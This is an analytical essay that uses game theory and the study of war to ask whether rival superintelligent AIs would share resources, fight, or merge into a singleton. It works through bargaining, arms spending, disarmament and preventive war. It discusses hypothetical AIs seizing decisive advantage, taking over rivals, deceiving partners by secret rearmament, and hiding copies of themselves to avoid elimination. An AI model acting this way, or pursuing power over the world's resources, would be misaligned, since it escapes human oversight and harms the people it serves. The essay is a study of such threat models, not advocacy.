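# When cooperation between superintelligent AIs would last, and when it would be only a temporary alliance

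## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence may one day far surpass human ability in nearly every field, and more than one such system may exist at the same time. The systems might belong to rival companies or states, or answer to nobody. If they are about equally strong, none can give the others orders, so each must decide how to deal with the rest. They could divide the world's resources and live side by side, fight until one remains, or pool everything under a single successor. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show which of these outcomes their incentives favour, as can the study of why states go to war.

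It is plausible that superintelligent AIs would cooperate to some extent, but that leaves open whether their cooperation would last. A temporary alliance is cooperation that ends when a particular enemy or advantage disappears. Until then, it can look much like lasting cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany in the Second World War, yet the Americans concealed their atomic bomb project from the Soviets while sharing the work with Britain and Canada. Within a few years of Germany's surrender in 1945, the Americans and Soviets were in an arms race.

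### Superintelligence, singleton and multipolar world

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the term, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar definition. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, because the ability has to extend to planning, engineering, persuasion and strategy. The definition does not specify what such a system would aim at. Bostrom holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently (the "orthogonality thesis"). If so, high intelligence alone would not make two superintelligences agree on what to do with the world. Here, an AI "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that it would choose the first if it could.

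*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, Bostrom's own term, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

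Bostrom also allows for a singleton with nobody in charge. A moral code might require its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, the rest may find it in their interest to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate all of society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is awkwardly broad for this question, because it includes ten AIs that keep a shared code perfectly, which most people would call a cooperating group. It is more useful to distinguish the cases by who holds power. In a multipolar world, several independent agents each hold power that the others cannot simply take. Ten AIs that respect a code because each could still hurt the others live in a multipolar world, but if they have given up the means to resist a common enforcer, they live in a singleton, even if it tolerates a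 lot of variety.

One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or disable all rivals together. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks. Clear historical examples are hard to find. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group thread on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men overcame empires of millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels contributed much to the Spanish victories, and a later commenter pointed out that an AI might find local rebels too. The same reader also suggested the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. The objection was that the Soviet Union had just survived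 the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, so destroying a few cities would not have defeated it.

Several superintelligences will face one another only if the first has not already won. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express this condition using three lengths of time. The first AI ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag in development plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. When they set the average lag at 60 units of time, attack at 6 and defence at 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, attack at 30 and defence still at 3, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. If the AIs are roughly equal, lag no longer matters, and the outcome depends on whether an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence.

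### Equilibrium, patience and the prisoner's dilemma

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points for player A, then for player B.

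| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Each player then gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

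The undated essay *Paths to singleton* describes how a group of AIs might end up in this position. They would all do better by trading than by spending resources on attack and defence. But retooling takes time and money, so the first to switch from trade to weapons would catch the others undefended.

Repetition can change the result, and how much depends on the agents' patience. Economists measure patience with the discount factor δ, the value an agent places on the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in two periods is worth 0.81. One point every period forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

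Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 5 immediately and 1 in every later period, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so cooperation is an equilibrium. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so cooperation collapses. The two values are equal at δ = 1/2.

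A risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience. An agent with δ = 0.99 that sees a 10 per cent chance each period that the relationship will end will behave as if its discount factor were about 0.89. A known end is worse. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither loses anything later by defecting in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Allies who can both predict when their enemy will be defeated have the same problem.

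### Two AIs and one flow of resources

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a betrayal could destroy the victim, which superintelligences would have to consider. A second example includes it. Two AIs of equal strength share a flow of whatever resources their goals require, such as energy, computing hardware or raw materials. The flow is worth 1 per period, so under an even split each AI receives 1/2. Either AI can try to take the whole flow at any time. If it succeeds, it has the whole flow from then on and the other has nothing.

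With δ = 0.99, the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and a half share is worth 50.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only the fear of later punishment sustains cooperation. In the two-AI example, that fear deters only takeover attempts that fail or stop halfway, because a defeated AI cannot punish anyone. The effect of patience is also ambiguous, because a more patient AI values both a long peace and sole ownership more, and in the same proportion. Owning the whole is worth twice as much as owning half at every discount factor. The argument that patient agents will cooperate therefore cannot simply carry over to the two-AI example.

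### Three tests for lasting cooperation

The exit test is whether any member would gain by leaving now. Leaving might mean attacking a partner, withholding a promised contribution or joining another group. In the two-AI example with δ = 0.99, an even split passes if the best alternative open to each AI is worth less than 50. An agreement that passes is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it without an outside enforcer because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Any alliance held together by incentives alone passes the test for as long as it holds, so passing now is little evidence that it will last.

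The lost-enemy test repeats the comparison for a world without the common enemy. Suppose a third AI threatens the two that share the flow, and is strong enough to beat either of them alone but not both together. Attacking one's partner is then close to suicide, since the winner would face the third AI alone. The even split passes the exit test by a huge margin, but most of that margin exists because of the third AI. Once the third AI is gone, attacking the partner is worth as much as a fight between two equals, and the split lasts only if it is still the better option. The wartime alliance against Germany failed this test.

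The power-shift test concerns changes in strength. Say one of the two AIs develops a better weapon and would now win a fight eight times in ten. Its half share is still worth 50, while a fight is worth 80 minus its losses from fighting, so the old split fails unless those losses exceed 30. A new split that gives the stronger AI more might pass. Cooperation can therefore survive a shift in power even when the original terms do not, provided the AIs can move to the new split without going to war.

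Lasting cooperation has to pass all three tests. An arrangement that passes the exit test but fails either of the others is a temporary alliance, no matter how well its members get along in the meantime.

### What it takes to win

For cooperation to win, it must be stable among its members, and they must also grow faster than outsiders. Suppose a large population of AIs meet in random pairs, turn their prisoner's dilemma points into growth, and cannot yet conquer one another. A fraction p of them cooperate with everybody and the rest always defect. Cooperators average 3p points per meeting. Defectors average 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, so AIs that cooperate with everybody grow more slowly than defectors whatever p is.

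If the cooperators can recognise each other and defect against everyone else, they average 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while defectors average 1. Cooperators therefore do better even as a small minority. Bostrom's self-enforcing code follows the same logic, so it depends on his proviso that agents can monitor who complies. If monitoring lowers the cooperators' score by k points per meeting, they stay ahead only while 2p is greater than k. When a tenth of the population cooperates, 2p is 0.2, so a loss of 0.3 points per meeting leaves them behind the defectors.

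### Three possible endings

The contest between equals could end in conquest by one, merger into one, or a lasting plurality. The AI researcher Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, divides the possible futures into only two categories, "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". Conquest and merger both belong under monotheism, but the losers get nothing from a conquest and a share of the result from a merger.

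Millidge associates conquest by one AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and with the discussion site LessWrong. In this ending, an AI improves itself over and over until no rival can keep up. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the motive in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that will have nuclear weapons a year before its rival can use its lead, or waste it and accept a cold war. Superintelligence would give a similar lead, and might allow a bloodless change of regime. The argument assumes that one side is ahead, so it applies to equals only if one of them later pulls ahead.

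In a merger, several AIs hand their resources to one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory, has argued that AIs could do this and would coordinate better as a result. The terms need not be equal. In an example from *Paths to singleton*, the weaker of two AIs holds 30 per cent of their combined resources and surrenders. The stronger AI then rewrites its own goals to spend up to 30 per cent of the total on what the weaker one wanted. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Conquest, merger or a universal code would each fulfil that forecast.

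Millidge expects a lasting plurality if no AI wins outright at the start, because the others would combine against any that pulled ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for a plurality more than they expect one. They think it would be safer for humanity, since some of the surviving AIs might take humanity's side. But they tentatively argue that attacks will take less time to prepare than defences, and less time than the second AI needs to catch up. Either condition would be enough to leave a single winner.

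## When two equal superintelligences would rather share than fight

Two equally strong AIs each have an even chance of winning a fight for the whole flow of resources. If fighting destroyed nothing, and twice the resources were worth twice as much to each AI, a sure half would be as good as an even chance of everything. The choice therefore depends on the resources lost through fighting or sharing, and on each AI's attitude to risk. Fighting destroys resources, which favours sharing. But sharing also uses up resources if each AI must stay armed in case the other attacks, and over a long enough peace, staying armed can use up more than a fight would destroy.

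### The bargaining range

War between rational leaders is hard to explain because it destroys part of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) gives the example of two states that can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they go to war instead, it costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole $100, so war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with a split of $60 and $40, or any other split that gives each more than $30.

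In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be what A and B would each lose by fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize's value. A expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. So A prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. The divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so such a division exists whenever either side would lose anything by fighting.

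If a fight between the two AIs would permanently destroy a tenth of the flow (d = 0.1), each AI expects half of the remaining 0.9 from fighting, or 0.45. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.45. At δ = 0.99, the even split is worth 50 to each AI and a fight is worth 45. If one AI had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 0.72 from a fight and the other would expect 0.18. The stronger AI's share could then range from 0.72 to 0.82, which is as wide as the range of 0.45 to 0.55 when the two are equal.

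Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what the winner would gain. Two AIs with little use for each other's resources would therefore have a wide bargaining range even if a fight would do little damage.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that if the weaker side knows how strong its opponent is, it does better to buy the opponent off than to fight, however large the concession. In the 80 per cent example, the weaker AI can hand over 0.72, which is all the stronger one could expect from fighting, and keep 0.28. Fighting would give the weaker AI only 0.18, and the difference of 0.1 is what the fight would destroy.

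Two equal AIs may not even need a treaty for a deal of this kind. In their survey *Causes of War*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a division in proportion to military strength. If both sides know how strong each is, and neither gains by striking first, each prefers its share to war, so the division enforces itself. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that neither side has to choose between weapons and other uses of its resources, and the result can fail without that assumption.

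### Indivisible prizes and attitudes to risk

Some prizes cannot be divided, such as a planet that one AI wants to keep intact and the other wants to take apart for materials. Fearon accepts that such cases could in principle make war rational, but doubts that they often do, because one side can usually pay the other or make concessions on another issue. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts among their families. Where no compromise seems possible, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually something other than indivisibility, such as domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, though that was physically possible.

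Powell goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves a bargaining range. War over such a prize is already a lottery, but it destroys value. The two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. For two equal AIs with d = 0.1, a fair draw is worth 0.5 to each and a fight is worth 0.45.

After the draw, the losing AI has nothing but can still expect 0.45 from a fight, so it would gain by breaking its word. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. An even split of a divisible prize avoids this problem because each AI holds a share worth more than it could expect from a fight. Two AIs could share energy or computing hardware out of self-interest alone, but a draw for the planet would work only if they had some way to hold the loser to the result.

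An AI's attitude to risk can widen or narrow the bargaining range. Economists describe this attitude with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each amount of resources. If an AI's utility is the square root of its share, a sure half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while an even gamble on all the resources is worth half of √1, or 0.5. Such an AI is risk-averse. It would accept a sure quarter of the resources, also worth 0.5, as readily as the gamble. Two such AIs would have a bargaining range from 0.25 to 0.75 even if fighting destroyed nothing. With linear utility, where value is proportional to the share, the sure half and the gamble are both worth 0.5, and only the losses caused by fighting would make sharing the better choice.

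An AI could also be risk-seeking. If its utility is x², where x is its share of the resources, a certain half is worth 0.25 to it and an even chance of getting everything is worth 0.5. It would therefore reject an even split unless fighting destroyed at least about 29 per cent of the resources. Powell's lottery, which destroys nothing, would still be better for two such AIs than fighting, but again the loser would have to honour the result.

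Which of these fits a superintelligence would depend on its goals. An AI that wants to make as many of something as possible would probably value resources roughly in proportion to their amount. An AI that mainly wants to keep some small thing safe would be strongly risk-averse, because it gains little from resources beyond a modest share. An AI whose goal is a single project that needs most of the available resources might find half of them nearly useless. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have been risk-seeking, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. That reason only partly applies to AIs. A destroyed AI can no longer pursue its goals, but some goals might still justify risking a fight.

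Risk aversion also weakens an AI's bargaining position. A rival that knows an AI would settle for a quarter may demand the other three quarters. Each AI therefore has a reason to appear bolder than it is, which is one of several ways hidden information can spoil a deal.

### When the victim cannot retaliate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the patience that cooperation needs depends on three payoffs: T for betraying a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. If one betrayal leads to defection forever, cooperation is at least as good when

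δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this gives a threshold of 0.5. Patience appears to help cooperation among people too. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas with an unknown number of rounds. They betrayed each other significantly less when further rounds were more likely.

The formula assumes that the victim survives to impose P. If betrayal eliminates the victim, the betrayer instead gets a payoff W in each later period, and cooperation requires R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δW. When T and W are both larger than R, no discount factor can sustain cooperation, because the right-hand side is a weighted average of T and W and is therefore also larger than R.

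Between two equal AIs, an attack succeeds only half the time, so W averages ½, the same as R under an even split. Patience then favours neither sharing nor fighting, and the better choice depends on how much each AI would lose by going to war and by keeping the peace.

*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) studies this reversal in a model of two countries. In each period, they choose how much to arm and then either divide a resource or fight over it. If neither can eliminate the other, and fighting destroys nothing, the threat of endless conflict can sustain complete disarmament whenever δ is at least 2/3. The paper then adds occasional opportunities for the winner of a fight to eliminate the loser permanently, at a fixed price. As δ approaches 1, lasting cooperation becomes impossible. The countries can still cooperate while no such opportunity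 exists, but when one arrives they arm heavily and fight. In the limit, each country can expect only half of what permanent disarmament would give it, because they spend the other half on weapons.

Until the opportunity arrives, an observer would see two patient countries sharing peacefully, with few weapons or none. This temporary alliance is especially easy to mistake for a lasting one, because no common enemy holds it together and nothing in the countries' behaviour shows that it will end.

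Whether cooperation lasts depends heavily on whether elimination is permanent. When Caro-Burnett and colleagues change their model so that the loser recovers after some time, patient countries can again sustain lasting cooperation in some cases, although cycles of peace and war are also possible. An AI that hid working copies of itself where no rival could find them might be very hard to eliminate permanently. It would then keep some power to retaliate, which would restore some of the force of the usual argument that patience supports cooperation.

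### The cost of staying armed

In Fearon's example, war causes losses and peace causes none. Powell points out that models with this assumption fit some wars badly. If uncertainty were the only obstacle to agreement, learning more about an opponent should make peace easier. But Britain grew surer during 1939 of what Hitler wanted, and concluded that it would rather fight than grant it. One explanation for such wars is that power is about to shift. Another is that staying armed uses up resources, which applies even when the opponents are equal and will remain so.

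Suppose that each of the two AIs spends m per period on arms. Peace is then worth (½ − m)/(1 − δ) to each. A fight costs each side C once, whether it wins or loses, and C includes the weapons it uses up. The winner takes the whole flow and, with no rival left, can stop spending on arms. Attacking is therefore worth p/(1 − δ) − C, where p is the attacker's chance of winning, and it pays when

(p − ½ + m)/(1 − δ) > C.

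If p = ½, m = 0.05 and C = 4, each AI spends a tenth of its income on arms, and a fight costs each of them as much as the whole flow yields in four periods.

| Discount factor δ | Value of armed peace | Value of attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 | peace |
| 0.98 | 22.5 | 21 | peace |
| 0.99 | 45 | 46 | attack |
| 0.999 | 450 | 496 | attack |

The two AIs would rather share than fight when δ is below 0.9875, because the losses from fighting outweigh the arms spending it might save. Above that value, they care so much about later periods that ending the arms spending is worth a one-time loss and a 50 per cent risk of destruction.

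A different split would not help. At δ = 0.99, armed peace is worth 90 to the two AIs together, while fighting is worth 92, or 46 each. No division of 90 can give both of them at least 46, so the bargaining range is empty. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, the economists McBride and Skaperdas (2014) stress that their model differs from other theories of war because identical opponents can fight even if they are free to compensate each other by any amount.

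The result depends on the fight having a one-off cost. If it instead destroys a fraction d of the flow forever, attacking is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Both sides of the comparison now contain the factor 1/(1 − δ), which cancels, and attacking pays when

p(1 − d) > ½ − m.

The AIs' patience does not affect whether they fight. With p = ½ and m = 0.05, they fight if the damage is less than 10 per cent and keep the peace if it is more, whether δ is 0.9 or 0.999. That threshold equals their combined arms spending. Powell derives essentially the same condition for very patient states: at least one prefers war if the fraction that war would destroy is smaller than the combined cost of deterrence. War is even more likely if arming for an attack gives a side an advantage.

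Powell's historical example is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 to John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State. Eisenhower worried that the United States would have to stay ready indefinitely to inflict more damage than the Soviet Union could. If the cost of this never ended, he wrote, it might lead to war or to some form of dictatorship, and Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. He seems to have doubted that the country could afford deterrence forever, but not that it would work. The United States did not attack, and the growth of the Soviet arsenal soon made the likely damage from a war far larger than any saving on arms.

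It is unclear whether the losses from a war between superintelligences would be temporary or permanent. Ruined factories seem like a temporary loss, because the winner can rebuild them. But if resources grow in proportion to what an AI already has, a winner that loses a tenth of its resources stays a tenth behind where it would have been for as long as growth continues. That loss is in effect permanent, unless growth eventually reaches a ceiling that the winner would have reached anyway, in which case the war only delays it. War is a greater danger if very patient AIs expect such a ceiling, because even a long delay would matter little to them.

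### Patience and the amount of arms

The worked example holds arms spending fixed, but real opponents choose how much to spend. More patient opponents have more to gain from winning, so they tend to buy more weapons. In the version of McBride and Skaperdas's model where each side chooses its own spending, and a fight destroys half of one period's prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the weapons on both sides. Patience then encourages war both by increasing arms spending and by making opponents give more weight to future arms spending.

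Economists had noticed earlier that patience can be harmful. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that the waste in their model of conflict rises with how much agents value the future. It also rises with the potential growth of resources, the size of the initial holdings and the effectiveness of conflict. All four could well be high for superintelligences.

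In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) explain how the same concern for the future can lead to open war. The rewards of a victory compound if doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow. A settlement divides what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, so two sides may fight even if neither is mistaken about anything. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this may help explain why the First World War went on after trench warfare had made its costs obvious to almost everyone. By then the two sides knew a good deal about each other's strength, but each could still hope to dominate far into the future. Leaders also had other reasons to continue, such as what defeat might do to them at home, so the example is suggestive at best.

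The argument does not depend on a single decisive battle, since McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, reach similar results when a side must lose several smaller conflicts before it drops out.

More weapons can make war less attractive by making it more destructive. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith et al., 2014) compares a model in which the damage from a fight is fixed with one in which it depends on arms, and finds that cooperation is more likely in the second. In the two-AI example, suppose each unit that an AI spends on arms per period adds k units to the permanent damage, so that d = km. Equal AIs fight when d is less than 2m, so they fight when k is less than 2. Weapons that threaten a lot of destruction for their cost, as nuclear weapons do, can therefore keep the peace however patient the AIs are. Expensive weapons that do little damage to the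 prize, such as constantly updated tools for taking over a rival's computers intact, would be the worst for peace.

### An experiment on patience and conflict

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two subjects competed for 100 points per round, and each chose once between "split" and "flip". Each subject paid a fee of 30 points, which stood for arms spending, though the instructions did not mention war. If both chose to split, each got 50 points minus the fee, or 20 points, in every round.

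If either subject chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. Conflict destroyed 30 points, so after the fee the winner got 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In each later round, the winner got all 100 points with no fee and the loser got nothing. A match continued after each round with a fixed probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. This probability took the place of the discount factor, and subjects knew it before they chose.

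In the theory, conflict has the higher expected payoff above a critical probability of D/(A + D), where D is the damage from conflict and A is the total fee the two subjects pay per round. Here the critical probability is 30/(60 + 30), or 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from conflict | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
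| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Subjects chose to flip rather than split far more often when the match might continue. The flip rates of 63 and 66 per cent were not significantly different, but the theory did not require a difference because both continuation probabilities were well above the critical probability. Either subject could force a conflict, so pairs settled much less often than individuals chose to split. At a continuation probability of 0.75, about a third of the choices were to split, but only 8 per cent of the pairs settled.

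The order of the matches made little difference to the main result. One group of 24 went through the probabilities in rising order, a second in falling order and a third in both, and all three flipped more when the future was longer. Of the 72 subjects, 39 followed the predicted pattern, flipping more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero. Afterwards, 52 subjects wrote that a longer future had made them more likely to flip and explained why. Two thirds of them had followed the predicted pattern, compared with a fifth of the others. McBride and Skaperdas take this as a sign that understanding the game led people to flip more, although being asked about it afterwards may have prompted some of the explanations.

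Dal Bó had used the same three continuation probabilities, so the two experiments can be compared. A longer expected future made people more cooperative when their victims could retaliate, and more aggressive when the loser was eliminated. This supports the view that patience has no fixed effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how often patient agents would fight. The two fees took 60 per cent of the prize in every peaceful round, whereas McBride and Skaperdas report that countries spent an average of about 2.5 per cent of their economic output on their militaries in 2007. If the fees had taken 2.5 per cent of the prize, the same formula would have given a critical probability of about 0.92. The subjects also had no way to agree on a lower fee, though any two intelligent opponents in their position would surely try to.

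### Agreed disarmament and what it requires

If spending on arms is what makes attacking worthwhile, two superintelligences could disarm instead. With m = 0 and δ = 0.99, each AI's half share is worth 50, compared with 45 under armed peace and 46 for an attack. Disarmament saves as much as victory would, without a fight or the risk of destruction. In the worked example, it beats war between equals at every discount factor, because both give each AI an expected half of the flow but only war adds losses.

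But disarmament can also make betrayal more likely to succeed. An attacker wins half the time while both AIs are armed, but once both have disarmed, the first to rearm might win almost every time. In the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, even a tiny amount of weaponry guarantees victory over an opponent that has none.

Suppose an AI that rearms in secret succeeds with probability q and then takes the whole flow, for a value of 100 − 4 = 96. If the other AI discovers the attempt in time, both rearm and fight on equal terms, which is worth 46. Keeping the agreement is worth 50, so the agreement holds only if

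96q + 46(1 − q) < 50,

which means that q must be below 8 per cent. At δ = 0.999, the limit falls to 0.8 per cent. More patient AIs therefore need better inspections, because the prize for successful cheating grows with patience while the one-off cost of a fight does not. If the fight would instead do permanent damage of 5 per cent, the limit is about 5 per cent at any level of patience.

Inspections must also use few resources. McBride and Skaperdas expect that opponents who value the future highly will have stronger incentives to build institutions, such as courts, that can enforce long-term agreements on arms. That is right if the alternative is an endless armed peace, because the savings from disarming then continue forever. It is less clear if the alternative is a fight with a one-time loss. In the worked example, disarmament is worth exactly 4 more to each AI than fighting, however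 patient the AIs are. At δ = 0.99, each AI could give up at most 0.04 per period for inspections before fighting became the better choice, and at δ = 0.999 only 0.004.

Two equal superintelligences could meet these conditions if weapons took a long time to build and were hard to hide, or if each AI kept a small protected force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Such a force would take some resources, but far fewer than full armament, and it would make cheating less likely to succeed. Otherwise, each AI would need to see enough of the other's hardware, software and plans to be almost sure it was not rearming, or it would need a way to make a promise it could not later break.

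## How changes in relative power break agreements

If two AIs are equally strong today but one is improving faster, the other can expect a worse deal later and may attack while it still has an even chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. It can break out even if both sides would rather share than fight and neither is mistaken about the other, because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms later. This is called a commitment problem.

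### Why the weakening side attacks first

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource flow (d = 0.2). At δ = 0.99, the undamaged flow is worth 100, so each AI expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting now. Next period, A will complete an improvement that permanently raises its chance of winning to 0.8.

An even split forever would be worth 50 to each AI. But after the improvement, A can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a fight, so it will accept no less than that, and B can keep at most 36. A could try to compensate B in advance by giving it the whole flow, worth 1, for the one period before the improvement. Even then, B attacks, because waiting is worth only 1 + 0.99 × 36 = 36.64 to it and attacking now is worth 40.

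The war hurts A too, since A expects 40 from it instead of 50. A would promise to keep sharing equally, and B would accept if it could rely on the promise. B cannot rely on it, because A would gain at least 14 by breaking it. A smaller rise in A's chance of winning would not cause a war. If the chance rose only to 0.7, A could insist on 56 afterwards and B could keep 44, so B would do better to wait and accept the worse terms.

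### Powell's condition

Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy. In each model, two sides divide a flow of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either side can use force to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys part of the flow. The share each side could lock in changes over time.

Let V be the value of the whole flow, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B can each secure by fighting in period t. If A is the rising side, it can offer B at most the whole flow in this period. For later periods, it can credibly promise only what is left after it takes its own fighting value, or V − M_A(t+1). B fights if M_B(t) is more than these two offers are worth together. Rearranged, the condition for war is

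δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which a fight would destroy. In the example, the left side is 0.99 × 64 − 40 = 23.36, which exceeds the right side, 100 − 80 = 20, so there is a war.

For very patient AIs, the condition becomes much simpler. If Δ is the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning, war follows when

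Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, any Δ above 0.25 leads to war between very patient AIs. Less patient AIs can tolerate a larger rise, up to about 0.26 at δ = 0.99 and 0.33 at δ = 0.9, because they care more about the generous terms they could get just before it. An AI that starts with an even chance of winning can gain at most 0.5, so if a fight would destroy more than a third of the flow, no rise is large enough to cause a preventive war between equals.

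### Striking first

An AI may also attack pre-emptively, because it fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose that two AIs are equally strong and that whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.5 + f, so striking first rather than second raises an AI's chance of winning by 2f. Powell shows that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the flow, no division satisfies both sides when 2f(1 − d) > d. If d = 0.2, this happens when f is above 0.125. At f = 0.125, an AI that strikes first wins 62.5 per cent of the time and expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 of the flow, which equals its half share, so any larger advantage makes striking first better than sharing equally.

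Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power. An AI that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning by 2f, where f is the amount that striking first raises a side's chance and being struck first lowers it. Both limits depend on how destructive a fight would be.

| Share of the flow that a fight destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that breaks the peace | First striker's chance of winning that breaks the peace |
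|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 0.05 | above 53% |
| 10% | above 0.11 | above 56% |
| 20% | above 0.25 | above 62.5% |
| 30% | above 0.43 | above 71% |

Some concessions shift power too, as with Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Computing hardware would do this for AIs, because it is both part of what they divide and a means of winning the next dispute. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell extends, B gives way step by step without a war as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, even though each one makes the next demand harder to resist. With permanent damage, war is certain only if a single concession would raise the rival's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d = 0.2. Handing over the only factory that makes its chips might shift power that much against B, but handing over a few more computers probably would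 not.

Shifts in power within one side can also break an agreement. If the AIs still answer to governments or companies, a leadership that needs a victory to stay in power may choose war over a settlement that would be better for its side as a whole. Powell shows that this can happen even if the balance of power between the two sides never changes.

### How far apart present AIs are

No superintelligence exists yet, but present models give some idea of how close the leading developers are to each other. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable was three points ahead on software engineering, so which model was stronger depended on the task. By November 2026, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra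 and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer could have a longer lead than its rivals know.

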